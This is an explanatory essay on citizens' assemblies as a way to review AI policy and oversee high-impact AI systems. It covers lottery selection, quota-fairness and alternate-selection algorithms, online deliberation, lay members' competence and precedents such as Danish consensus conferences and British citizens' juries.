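# Digital citizens' assemblies for reviewing AI policy recommendations and overseeing high-impact AI systems

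## What a citizens' assembly is and what it could be asked to do about AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery to mirror a population, who study a public question, deliberate on it and make recommendations to whoever has to decide. The lottery, which political scientists call sortition, replaces election or appointment. Members need no expertise and don't represent a party. According to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that designs and promotes assemblies, citizens' juries, panels and councils are much the same thing, and the name varies with size and country. The general term for all of them is "mini-public". Public authorities have asked such groups about abortion law, hospital sites, city budgets and climate policy. Since 2023, several scholars and campaigners have proposed asking them about artificial intelligence too.

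### From the mandate to the reply

To illustrate the stages, suppose a national welfare office wants software to select benefit claims for fraud checks, and the minister responsible asks an assembly for advice.

The minister starts by writing a mandate, which states what the assembly has to answer, what it may see and what the government will do with the answer. The wording matters a lot. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who assessed almost 300 deliberative processes for the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies), pass on advice from newDemocracy, an Australian foundation. It recommends posing a question rather than a subject, building the trade-off into it, and avoiding anything that people can answer with a yes or a no. The minister could therefore ask "On what conditions, if any, may the office let software select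 claims, when checks recover public money and a wrong flag can leave a family without income?" rather than "May the office use the software?" The mandate also settles how much weight the answer will carry. In the vast majority of the cases that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė studied, the assembly could only advise.

Organisers then hold a lottery, usually in two steps. They first post invitations to randomly chosen people, typically 10,000 to 20,000 of them, according to Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*. They then draw again from those who accept, using quotas for traits such as age and income so that the final group resembles the population.

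The members then learn about the issue. In the welfare case, they would hear from the office, the firm that wrote the software, claimants it might flag, and statisticians with no stake in the matter. Experts came to present and answer questions in 79% of the processes that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė examined, but members had the right to ask for further information or speakers in only 35%. If members lack that right, the organisers decide what they learn.

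Members then deliberate, led by trained facilitators. They compare the options and work out the downsides of each and who would bear them. They look for common ground, so they end with a joint judgement, which a survey of the same people would not produce. DemocracyNext advises members to agree at the start on the values that will guide their choices, partly because this gives them practice at deciding together before they face the hard question.

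Drafting takes several rounds, in which small groups write proposals and the whole assembly reviews them. DemocracyNext suggests showing a draft to the authority that commissioned the assembly, so that it can ask what a passage means. Our minister might ask whether "human review" covers every flagged claim or only the appeals. The members decide the final text.

DemocracyNext recommends requiring 75–80% support before a recommendation goes into the report. In practice, Česnulaitytė found that full-scale assemblies most often decided by majority and printed the dissenting opinions in a minority report. If 60% of the members wanted to forbid the software altogether, that proposal would lead the report under majority rule but would be left out under DemocracyNext's threshold.

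In the last step of the OECD's sequence, the authority responds to each recommendation and gives its reasons, an obligation known as a duty to reply. DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* also proposes a public progress report after three months and another every six months after that. In practice, authorities have been less formal. In two-thirds of the cases in Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė's data, they discussed the recommendations with the members face to face, but this does not replace written reasons.

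The best-known example is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018, which had about 100 members and considered five subjects, including the constitutional amendment on abortion. Parliament debated the assembly's recommendations, which did not themselves change the law, and the government then called a referendum on the amendment.

### Size, length and number

Over 1,000 citizens' assemblies have taken place worldwide since 2004, according to People Powered, an organisation that supports public participation. This round figure comes from an event announcement, *1,000 Citizens’ Assemblies Later, What’s Changed?* (2026), which does not give a method for the count. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* provides an older but more careful count of 716 processes in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023, in which public authorities involved more than 80,000 randomly selected people.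 Of the 148 most recent processes, 70% were local or regional.

Both totals are based on a loose definition of "assembly." Česnulaitytė sorted 289 processes by design, using data up to October 2019, and only six matched the Irish assembly in size and length. Most of the others were far smaller.

| Design | Average members per panel | Average meeting days | First to last meeting | Times used to October 2019 |
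|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly (full-scale) | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | 6 |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | 115 |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | under a week | 14 |

Unlike the other designs, a deliberative poll produces no joint recommendations. Its organisers survey the participants and measure how their opinions change. The designs differ as sharply in cost as in length. Česnulaitytė's *Key trends* reports an average cost of about €1.8 million for a full-scale assembly and about €67,000 for a jury. A proposal for "a citizens' assembly on AI" could therefore mean a year's work by a hundred people or four days' work by thirty. Nearly all of these bodies met to consider one question and then dissolved. Standing assemblies, which are permanent but rotate their members, are still rare.

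### Lay panels on technology before AI

Asking ordinary people to judge new technologies predates the current debate about AI. Denmark set up a Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to assess what innovations would mean for Danish society, and the Board wanted to involve citizens. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) recounts how the Board adapted the consensus development conference, an American format from 1977 in which medical experts assessed medical technologies, by replacing the experts with lay people.

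*The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation of the format, describes a panel of 12 to 16 lay people who prepared over two weekends. By the end of the second, they had written their own questions and chosen the experts they wanted to hear. On a third weekend, they cross-examined those experts in front of journalists and interested parties. They then wrote a consensus document without taking a majority vote.

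The Board held more than 20 of these conferences between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation. At one in March 1999, 14 panel members considered genetically modified food and declined to call for a ban. They asked for strict risk evaluation and efficient controls, full information for consumers, and rules to keep companies from forming monopolies. They also wanted more public money for research so that the authorities licensing and inspecting the products would be as competent as the manufacturers. That request would apply with little change to regulators of AI companies.

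The effect on policy is harder to establish. Participedia has no information on what became of the 1999 recommendations. The first conference, in 1987, covered gene technology in industry and agriculture. The Danish parliament afterwards decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme, but the conference may not have caused that decision. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed and interviewed members of that parliament and came to see participation as an aid rather than a substitute. Česnulaitytė reports that deliberative processes frequently addressed technology between 1995 and 2005 but did so less often afterwards. The Danish government dissolved the Board in 2011, and a private foundation carries on its work.

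The idea resurfaced after the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus both told the US Congress that AI needed a regulatory agency like the one for food and drugs. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) pointed out a month later, in the *Fortune* article *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, that neither had mentioned the public. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, Andrew Sorota was then a researcher at the philanthropic initiative Schmidt Futures, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's digital minister. They wanted the United Nations to commission a global assembly that would build a consensus on the boundaries of AI and draw up a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would then write specific policies for their own legal and political settings, and online platforms would gather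 the views of people not chosen by lottery. The governing body would include members of earlier assemblies and be balanced between the global North and South.

As evidence, they cited the Irish and French assemblies, Taiwan's mass online consultations, a pilot global assembly on climate in 2021, and discussion forums that Meta had run with 6,000 randomly selected users. These precedents show that individual components can work, but not that they work together, across the world, on a technology that private companies control. Landemore and colleagues conceded that the question of who would design and govern the undertaking remained open. The essay discloses that Landemore was advising an OpenAI programme on democratic input at the time. Since then, Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* has campaigned to build citizen deliberation into international AI governance, and Landemore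 (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, has proposed that an assembly slow the most dangerous AI development.

### Two kinds of recommendation, and the systems that matter

"AI policy recommendation" can mean two things. One is a recommendation about how to regulate or use AI, usually made by experts or officials. In September 2026, for instance, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new independent oversight body, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). An assembly could say whether the public would accept the trade-offs in that proposal.

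The other is an AI-produced recommendation, meaning policy advice on any subject that an AI system generated or substantially shaped. In a hypothetical case, a health ministry asks a language model to rank ten ways of cutting hospital waiting times and then adopts the ranking. The closest documented practice appears in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), which draws on 50 uses of AI in public participation and sorts the applications into nine types. These include simulation and sense-making, in which software condenses many contributions into themes. If officials write a proposal from such a summary, the software has helped shape the advice, even though a person wrote every word. A reviewing assembly would then have to ask what the summary left out as well as whether the proposal is sound.

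The assemblies' oversight role would cover high-impact AI systems, meaning systems whose errors or misuse can seriously harm people's rights, safety or livelihood. They include systems that public bodies use to make decisions about individuals, like the fraud software above, and frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A program that sorts holiday photographs does not qualify. This is a working definition, not taken from a statute, but it follows the same logic as the British committee, which wants the law to classify AI systems by risk and put heavier obligations on the riskier ones. The committee is worried about discrimination, intrusions on privacy, and significant decisions that people cannot effectively challenge because they do not know that an AI system contributed, or how.

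A digital citizens' assembly meets wholly or partly online, or uses software to collect, sort or summarise views. Neither practice is unusual now. The OECD's *Innovative public participation* reports that online deliberation was the most used medium for deliberative processes in 2021. The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, which had AI among its topics, made more limited use of digital tools. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU states met for three sessions over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, while other Europeans submitted proposals through an online platform. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the Commission said the results would inform its work, a much vaguer response than a reply to each recommendation.

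### Four tasks an assembly might take on

Whether an assembly is useful for governing AI depends on the job it is given. In August 2026, one commentator proposed separating four jobs that discussions of AI governance tend to lump together. The argument is not based on a trial, but the distinctions are useful.

An assembly could first be asked to state a society's values, meaning what it wants from AI and how much risk it will accept to get it. The commentator thinks assemblies are exceptionally well suited to this because no profession has special authority on purposes and fair burdens, and because the answer isn't urgent, so slow deliberation does no harm. The commentator's precedent is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate of 2019–2020, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while arguing over who should bear the burden.

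The commentator considers an assembly the wrong body for diagnosing a technical incident, however. When a system fails or does something dangerous, somebody has to find out quickly what happened, and assemblies meet over weeks or months. The work calls for specialised knowledge that members usually lack. It may also require details that are dangerous to spread, such as how to repeat the failure, and every extra reader adds to that risk. The commentator does not conclude from this that citizens are incapable of understanding an incident.

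In an emergency, officials have to act fast, but in a democracy they should also stay within limits the public has accepted. The suggested solution is for the assembly to help set these limits before any emergency. It might recommend, for example, that a regulator may switch off a public-sector system immediately on its own authority, provided that it publishes its reasons within a week and never cuts off payments that people live on. During an emergency, officials would then decide alone, within those limits.

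The fourth job is to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. The assembly compares what officials did with widely shared norms, including any that an earlier assembly set. The commentator pairs this job with the first because speed no longer matters and the assembly is again judging what is acceptable.

A checklist from a 2005 Kettering Foundation guidebook, reproduced by Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, supports part of this. It rules out public deliberation on issues that are solely technical or require an immediate response, which excludes diagnosing incidents and making decisions mid-emergency. It also rules out questions that need only a yes or a no, and "did the regulator act legitimately?" looks very much like one. A review would need a different mandate, perhaps asking where officials departed from the agreed norms and what should happen as a result.

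The four jobs are also less separate than they look. Reviewers cannot judge whether officials overreacted until someone has told them how dangerous the incident was, so the fourth job depends on the results of the second, and whoever made the diagnosis gains considerable influence over the verdict. Limits set in advance have a similar weakness, because members can only plan for emergencies that someone has described to them. The commentator offers a precedent for only the first job.

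## How members are chosen

Joining a citizens' assembly is voluntary, and most people ignore the invitation. Those who accept differ from those who don't, and the quotas in the second draw are meant to correct for this. Recruitment for a recent Swiss assembly on AI is a good test of how well they do.

### From 7,000 letters to 40 seats

Forty people from French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends in November 2025 deliberating about AI. The EPFL AI Center, a university research centre, organised the event with the University of Geneva, and the figures below come from its final report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

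The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 and over, balanced by sex and age group. Each person was invited by letter to fill in a questionnaire about AI and say whether they could attend for four days. About 10% (734 people) answered. Of these, 177 were willing and available, and the organisers selected 40, or one for every 175 letters sent.

| Group | People | University-level education | Left (0–3) | Centre (4–7) | Right (8–10) |
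|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 44.0% | 25.8% | 63.0% | 11.2% |
| Willing and available | 177 | 49.2% | 27.3% | 65.8% | 6.8% |
| Seated | 40 | 37.5% | 29.7% | 62.2% | 8.1% |

The political columns cover only people who placed themselves on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right).

The people willing to give up four days were more often graduates, and less often on the political right, than the respondents as a whole. They were also more likely to live in the canton of Vaud, where EPFL is (26.6% against 17.3%), perhaps because they had less far to travel. To counter this volunteer bias, the organisers set targets for each trait, based on population statistics and the available responses. They gave every volunteer a probability of selection, adjusted to bring the draw as close as possible to all the targets at once. When someone declined, they drew a replacement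 in the same way.

The draw clearly worked for education. Fifteen of the 40 members had a university-level education, whereas the volunteers' rate would have produced about 20. The members' share, 37.5%, is also lower than the respondents' 44%, which is probably an improvement, since the respondents had selected themselves too.

The draw did less to correct the political imbalance. The right gained a little, but so did the left, and the gap between them grew from 14.6 points among respondents to 20.5 among volunteers and 21.6 among members. Only 37 members gave a position, so each accounts for almost three points, and I would conclude only that the draw left the political balance roughly unchanged.

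The biggest loss came earlier, when nearly 6,300 people did not answer. Weighting the volunteers cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded. The EPFL AI Center attributes the low response to short deadlines and the technical subject, which may have put off people who felt unfamiliar with AI. Their absence is the most worrying one for an assembly on AI. The questionnaire asked about familiarity with AI and attitudes to it, but the organisers list neither among the traits they balanced. A future assembly could easily balance both.

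### Fair chances within the quotas

A quota is usually a range. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin with 40–44 Democrats, 40–44 Republicans and 12–20 undecided voters, which must also include 30–36 college graduates. Computer scientists have written algorithms that select members at random while guaranteeing that the panel falls within every range. A weighted draw like the Swiss one does not guarantee this.

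A drawback of quotas is that volunteers from a scarce group are much more likely to be chosen than volunteers from a plentiful one. Suppose 8 graduates and 2 non-graduates volunteer for 4 seats, and the quotas give 2 seats to each group. Both non-graduates are certain to get in, while the graduates compete for the other two seats, so their chances average 25%. In a draw without quotas, all ten volunteers would have had a 40% chance.

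Organisers cannot close that gap without loosening the quotas, but they can avoid making it worse. A careless procedure might meet the quotas by always seating the same two graduates, leaving the other six with no chance. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm designed to prevent this. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) summarises the algorithm's aim as making everyone's chances as equal as possible while still meeting the goals for representation.

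The algorithm draws a whole panel at once instead of picking people one by one. It considers only panels that meet every quota and gives each a probability of being drawn. A volunteer's chance of a seat is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include them. The algorithm sets those probabilities so that the lowest chance any volunteer has is as high as possible. With that fixed, it raises the next lowest as far as it can, and so on.

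In the example, 28 panels meet the quotas, one for each possible pair of graduates. Each graduate appears in seven of them, so if every panel is equally likely to be chosen, each graduate has a 25% chance of selection. The non-graduates appear in all 28, so their chance is 100%. No other probabilities can raise the lowest chance above 25%, because the eight graduates' chances must add up to 2, the number of seats they fill.

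Making all valid panels equally likely is fair here, but it often isn't when there are two traits to balance. Suppose a two-person panel must have one graduate and one non-graduate, and one younger and one older person. The volunteers are three younger graduates, three older non-graduates, one older graduate and one younger non-graduate. Nine valid panels pair a younger graduate with an older non-graduate, and only one pairs the last two people. If all ten panels are equally likely, the first six volunteers each have a 30% chance of being chosen and the last two each have 10%. The algorithm would give the panel with the last two people a probability of 25% and split the rest evenly among the other nine, so that all eight volunteers have a 25% chance. With 177 volunteers for 40 seats, there are about 10<sup>40</sup> possible panels before quotas, too many to work out these probabilities by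 hand.

This kind of fairness applies only among volunteers, so a person who threw the letter away has no chance of being chosen. Quotas also reward lying. In the first example, a graduate who hid their degree would compete with two others for the two non-graduate seats, and their chance would rise from 25% to 67%. Assos and colleagues list resistance to manipulation as an aim of research on these algorithms.

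### What small numbers cost and what quotas miss

The argument for giving people unequal chances of selection is that assemblies are small, so a simple random draw can leave out minorities by chance. A minority that makes up 5% of the population would get two of 40 seats on average, but about 13% of draws would include no one from that minority (0.95 to the power of 40), and about 40% would include at most one. With 100 seats, the chance of including no one falls to 0.6%.

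Quotas remove this risk for the traits organisers specify, provided enough people with those traits volunteer. They don't reduce it for other traits, and they reduce it only slightly for combinations of traits. For example, a panel can meet its quotas for women and for under-25s even if all its under-25s are men.

A mix of backgrounds does not guarantee a mix of opinions either. The best evidence comes from the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, the 2021 pilot in which 100 people from 49 countries met online. Its members closely matched the world population on gender, age and attitude to climate change. Of the members, 32% did not think that climate change was a global crisis, against a target of 33.1%. Yet Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the assembly in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* and found that, in their discussions, members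 rarely denied the urgency of the problem or questioned economic growth.

In *The Global Climate Assembly*, De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues suggest that the attitude question was partly at fault. "Global" and "crisis" can mean different things in translation, so a "no" did not necessarily mean scepticism, and local recruiters struggled to find people who would answer "no". Both groups of researchers also suspect that the way experts framed the material contributed, which no selection method can fix. An assembly on AI would have the same problem if it asked volunteers whether they were "for or against AI" and treated the answers as a full range of views.

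The Global Assembly also shows that a good match with the population does not prove that members were selected at random. Its organisers picked 100 places on the map by lottery and found a local organisation near each, called a community host. Each host put forward four to six people, and a second lottery picked one person per place from the resulting pool of 675. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, describes the hosts as knocking on doors at random and approaching people in the street. But some of those involved told Curato and colleagues that some members knew their hosts from language courses or from work in civil society groups, and that some called them friends, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation.

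The hosts recruited partly through acquaintances because lockdowns prevented door-knocking in many places, approaching strangers about a political event was difficult under authoritarian governments, and one Latin American host considered street recruitment too dangerous. Curato and colleagues add that an impersonal lottery may be impossible in a tight-knit community. Still, recruiting through acquaintances tends to favour people with connections, and this bias will not appear in the demographic tables.

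### Replacing members who drop out

A balanced panel can become unbalanced before it meets, because months may pass between the draw and the first session and some members drop out in that time. Assos and colleagues compared dropout rates across 25 assemblies, 22 in Canada and three in the United States. Rates were highest among young people, the least educated, members of racial minorities, Indigenous people and those without settled housing. The researchers suspect the causes are illness, childcare that falls through, last-minute work demands and transport problems, which are harder for people with less money to manage. Dropout therefore tends to remove the people for whom organisers set quotas.

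Organisers can draw again if members cancel early, as they did in Switzerland, but it is too late to recruit when members fail to turn up on the first morning. Many organisers therefore keep alternates on standby, whom they have to choose before they know who will be missing. Some pick a complete duplicate panel and pay it to attend the first day. Others over-recruit from the groups they expect to drop out most. Alternates chosen in the same proportions as the panel may not match the members who drop out. For example, if a panel has 20 renters, each with a 20% chance of dropping out, and 20 homeowners, each with a 5% chance, it will lose four renters and one homeowner on average, but five proportional alternates would include only two or three renters.

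The method that Assos and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. Estimate each member's chance of dropping out from the records of earlier assemblies.
2. Simulate many possible first days by tossing a weighted coin for each member. A full list is out of reach, since a panel of 40 has about a trillion possible combinations of absentees.
3. Search for the set of alternates that, averaged over the simulations, allows organisers to get closest to the original quotas.
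4. When the real absences are known, seat the best replacements from that set.

"Closest" can mean two things here. A strict score depends only on whether the panel meets every quota. A graded score adds up the size of each miss, so a panel with 27 graduates, three short of a range of 30–36, gets 3/36 for that quota. The difference matters when the estimated dropout rates are wrong. If organisers confuse a group that never drops out with one that occasionally does, the method can, under the strict score, choose all its alternates from the group that doesn't need them. Assos and colleagues prove that even a tiny error in the estimates can ruin the result in this way. They also prove that, under the graded score, the extra damage is at most proportional to the error and to the number of groups with quotas, although this proof assumes that organisers can seat more replacements than there were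 absentees.

In tests on data from real assemblies, the method came closer to the quotas than the usual rules of thumb and needed fewer alternates. Assos and colleagues admit that their data were poorly suited to estimating dropout rates. They also assume that members drop out independently of each other, but a single event, such as a rail strike, could cause many to drop out at once.

### What meeting online changes

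Online meetings remove some of these obstacles because nobody has to travel, so people who live near the venue lose their advantage. With enough support, organisers can also recruit people who rarely take part in assemblies. Around 70% of the Global Assembly's members earned less than 10 dollars a day, according to the University of Canberra. Members received a stipend, and those who needed it got an interpreter and temporary internet access near their homes, sometimes in the host's house.

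The same arrangements created new barriers. De Pryck and colleagues report that some women could not safely walk to the wi-fi point for late-night sessions, which the organisers had scheduled on the assumption that members were free and safe in the evening. People unused to video meetings found it harder to join in, partly because speakers took formal turns and much body language was lost. Curato and colleagues also report power cuts and poor connections, and conclude that adjusting the design cannot overcome problems that are part of members' daily lives.

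Online recruitment can also exclude people. The Swiss assembly deliberated in person and sent its invitations by post, but respondents had to complete the recruitment questionnaire online. This is a problem for an assembly on AI, because people who avoid the internet probably also have the least experience of AI. Offering a paper form and a telephone number would be a cheap precaution, whether or not the assembly is digital.

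### People who work in AI

A lottery for an assembly on AI will sometimes select someone who builds or sells AI. None of the traits the EPFL AI Center lists for its draw concerns a volunteer's employer, so a rule about employers would have to be added.

Barring everyone with a stake is not workable. In the Swiss survey, 34% of respondents thought it likely that AI would replace or deeply transform their own job within five years. A software engineer might benefit from lenient rules and a translator from strict ones. A narrower rule would exclude people whose employer made, sells or runs the system under review, and ask all other members to declare their connections. For the welfare office's fraud software, this would exclude staff of the office and the supplier, though they could still appear as witnesses, while a programmer at a bank could serve. For an assembly on frontier models, the rule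 would probably also have to cover rival developers and large investors, since a decision about one company's model affects its competitors.

Although AI workers are members of the public, one who sits on a 40-person assembly could influence the discussion by more than a single vote. De Pryck and colleagues found that some members of the Global Assembly treated better-informed members as authority figures. An engineer at a table of non-experts could easily become an unofficial expert whom nobody chose or cross-examined.

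Organisers also have a stake in the outcome. The EPFL AI Center works on AI, and the assembly's proposals included long-term funding for research. This is not evidence that the Center steered the assembly, and an outside association, Demoscan, designed the process. But an organiser with nothing to gain would have avoided the question of steering.

### Extra seats for the people most affected

Some theorists think an assembly should not aim to resemble the population when a decision affects some people much more severely than others. De Pryck and colleagues start from the "all-affected" principle, which holds that everyone a decision may affect should be able to influence it. Critics find this principle too broad and vague, and the political theorist Afsoun Afsahi has proposed giving priority to the "most-deeply affected" instead.

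Suppose that 5% of adults claim the benefits that the fraud software checks. Their proportional share of a 40-person panel is two seats, which a quota could guarantee. The dispute is about whether they should get six. With only two claimants, most small-group discussions would include no one who knows what it is like to lose a payment by mistake. But four more seats for claimants means four fewer for other people, so the panel would no longer match the makeup of the public. Whoever decides who counts as "affected" also gains a good deal of power, since taxpayers, caseworkers and people who may need benefits next year could all say that they are.

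The number of seats claimants hold matters even more if the assembly needs a large majority. At an 80% threshold, the top of DemocracyNext's recommended range, nine of 40 members can keep a proposal out of the report by opposing it. Two claimants would need seven allies to do that, and six would need three. I think a guaranteed proportional share, with more claimants as witnesses, is the easier arrangement to defend, but it becomes weak when the group is so small that its share is less than one seat.

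This happened to the Pacific island states in the Global Assembly. The evaluation by Curato and colleagues lists the Pacific islands, the Bahamas, Haiti and Puerto Rico among the territories badly affected by climate change that the lottery did not select. Ohren and colleagues write that an algorithm, on grounds of fairness, excluded participants from countries that are among the most exposed to climate change. They cite Alnemr's 2021 doctoral thesis on algorithms in deliberative democracy, *Citizens and intelligent machines*, for the premise that fairness depends on context.

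The algorithm drew 100 points on the map, weighted by population, with a cap to stop populous countries from being overrepresented. No rule excluded small island states, but one with a million inhabitants had only about a 1.3% chance of getting a point. Australia got no points, which the University of Canberra attributes to its comparatively small population. De Pryck and colleagues count a single member from small island developing states, but Curato and colleagues list locations in Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Singapore, all of which the UN places in that category. Such states hold slightly less than 1% of the world's population, so as a group they were fairly well represented, although those in the Pacific got no points.

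The criticism still applies to the organisers' choice of weights. Ohren and colleagues also argue that people present selection as a neutral technical step when it rests on political decisions about which categories matter. Weighting by population rather than by exposure to climate change was such a decision. The University of Canberra quotes a description of the assembly's principles that includes both proportional representation and hearing from the most affected regions, but organisers cannot fully achieve both with 100 seats.

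The organisers have not addressed this problem directly, but they hope to use 1,000 points in future draws, according to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, which also offers the data and code for anyone to inspect. The larger draw would raise the chance of selection for a state of a million people to only about 12%. Reserving a seat for the region would solve the problem but make the assembly somewhat less proportional.

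A successor assembly on food and climate seated 105 people from more than 60 countries in 2026, a wider spread with almost the same number of seats. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* lists "lived experience" with age, gender, geography, income and education as things its lottery should reflect. That could make room for the people most affected, but organisers would first have to decide which experiences count, and they have no census on which to base each one's share of seats.

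## How lay members learn enough to judge technical questions

A well-run lottery produces an assembly that resembles the public, so most members will never have had to evaluate a statistical model. An assembly on AI therefore has to teach them a lot in a few days without steering their conclusions.

### The competence objection

The case against lay judgement applies even to capable, diligent members. Suppose the supplier of a welfare office's fraud-detection software tells the assembly that it is 95% accurate. To check this, a member would need the test data, the time to go through it and enough statistics to know what to look for. Few members will have all of these, so most will have to decide whether to believe the supplier. They can go by credentials, confidence and clarity, but someone selling a product may have all three. Another expert could check the figure, but members would then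 have to decide whether to trust that expert. And since organisers usually pick the experts, they may in effect determine the assembly's verdict.

A true statement can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the software is right about 95% of the fraudulent claims and 95% of the honest ones. It will flag 950 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 84% of the claims it flags are honest. The supplier can truthfully call the software "95% accurate", but a member who heard only that would probably expect a much smaller share of the flags to be wrong.

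Philosophers disagree about how much the public's opinion of experts should matter. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik argue that a person has expert authority only if the public sees them as an expert. Watson (2025) raises three objections, including one about whether the public can evaluate expert claims and another about whether transparency is enough to create trust. An assembly would face the transparency problem because publishing the software's code does little to build trust among members who can't read it.

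### Which parts of a technical question are about values

The usual reply is that members don't have to do the statistician's job. One setting of a fraud-detection system might catch 950 frauds but wrongly flag 4,950 people, while a stricter setting might catch only 700 frauds but wrongly flag 990 people. Statisticians can supply these figures, but choosing between the settings means deciding how much distress is justified to prevent the loss of public money, which is not a statistical question.

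Two British citizens' juries considered a choice of this kind in February 2019. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report that each jury had 18 members and met for five days, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. They had to say whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. For each of four situations, the jurors chose between three systems:

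- an expert system, less accurate than a human expert but able to give a full explanation
- a random forest, as accurate as a human expert, which could show which factors mattered but not how
- a deep learning system, more accurate than a human expert but unable to give any explanation

| Situation | Votes for the expert system | Votes for the random forest | Votes for deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
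| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donor kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting for a job | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors gave sensible reasons for the difference. In medicine, they thought a correct answer could save a life and that patients rarely ask how a doctor reached a diagnosis. One group compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order the balls came out. But a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender can use one in rehabilitation.

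The juries' answers may differ from those of professionals. In an earlier survey of 170 doctors, 88% preferred explainable AI, but they were not asked to give up any accuracy for it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, helped fund the study and drew on the juries' results for its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

There are good reasons not to treat the votes as the settled view of the British public. The organisers recruited mostly through a job website and selected 36 of 451 applicants to match the population, rather than holding the kind of lottery described earlier. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that the medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, whereas the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems. Hearing from a rejected job applicant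 or a former prisoner might have changed some votes.

The two juries also disagreed about recruitment, despite hearing the same presentations. The Manchester jury split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the random forest. Either jury alone would have given a much more or much less confident answer than the two together support.

### Where facts and values run together

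The juries could concentrate on values because the organisers had settled the facts for them. The organisers chose accuracy levels that made the choices clear but were not necessarily realistic. A real assembly would have to ask whether the trade-off presented to it existed. As van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge, a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one, and then nobody has to give up accuracy to get an explanation. A supplier who told an assembly that requiring explanations would lead to more deaths would be making a factual claim, and members who accepted it might be weighing values in a dilemma that did not exist.

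Some jurors did question the facts, making technical criticisms that did not require a technical education. One doubted that AI could detect anything as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend. Another noticed that kidney transplant data come from people who were well enough to have a transplant, so a system trained on those data might favour patients who were already healthier.

The fraud software has the same problem. To measure its accuracy, the office needs a list of past fraudulent claims, and it only has the ones its investigators caught. If they spent years checking single parents more often than other people, the list will contain a disproportionate number of single parents, and software trained on it may look accurate because it repeats the investigators' habits. The accuracy figure therefore depends on earlier decisions about whom to suspect. An assembly that accepted the figure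 as fact and debated only what to do about it would also be accepting those decisions.

### How a technical agency used a citizens' council

Britain has tried a standing division of labour between experts and lay people. In 2002 NICE, the agency that advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth paying for, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. NICE chose them from applicants, aiming for a cross-section of the population. NICE's expert committees assessed drugs, while the Council considered the moral questions that kept coming up in the committees' work.

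The Council considered whether a patient's age should affect their treatment. It opposed favouring people because of their age alone but accepted that age could count where it indicated how well a treatment would work or how risky it would be. NICE adopted a similar position in *Social Value Judgements*, which sets out the principles its committees should follow. The arrangement meant members did not have to understand each clinical trial, and their answer could apply to many drugs.

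The answer on age also shows that a value judgement can quickly raise a factual question. The committees had to rely on clinical evidence to establish whether age predicts the benefit of a particular treatment. The Council's influence also had limits. In 2006 most members supported some form of "rule of rescue", meaning a willingness to spend more than usual to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. NICE declined to adopt such a rule in the 2008 edition of *Social Value Judgements*, saying it also had to consider patients who were anonymous and had no one to argue for them.

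An AI regulator could copy this arrangement. A council might decide that a public body should accept more missed frauds to avoid cutting off an honest claimant, and technical staff would apply that principle to each system. The council would have to review the results occasionally, because staff could unintentionally change the principle when they decide what counts as "cutting off".

### Whether a varied group can get the facts right

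Landemore goes further than the defence based on values. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a diverse group can be better at finding correct answers than a group of individually more able people. Part of her case rests on the following equation, which the social scientist Scott Page has popularised:

*squared error of the group's average guess = average squared error of the members' guesses − variance of the guesses*

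Suppose the software wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants with irregular incomes, and three members guess 4%, 10% and 22%. Their average guess is 12%, so the group's squared error is 4. The members' squared errors are 36, 0 and 144, which average 60. The difference of 56 is the variance of their guesses. The group does much better than its members do on average because the low and high errors partly cancel out.

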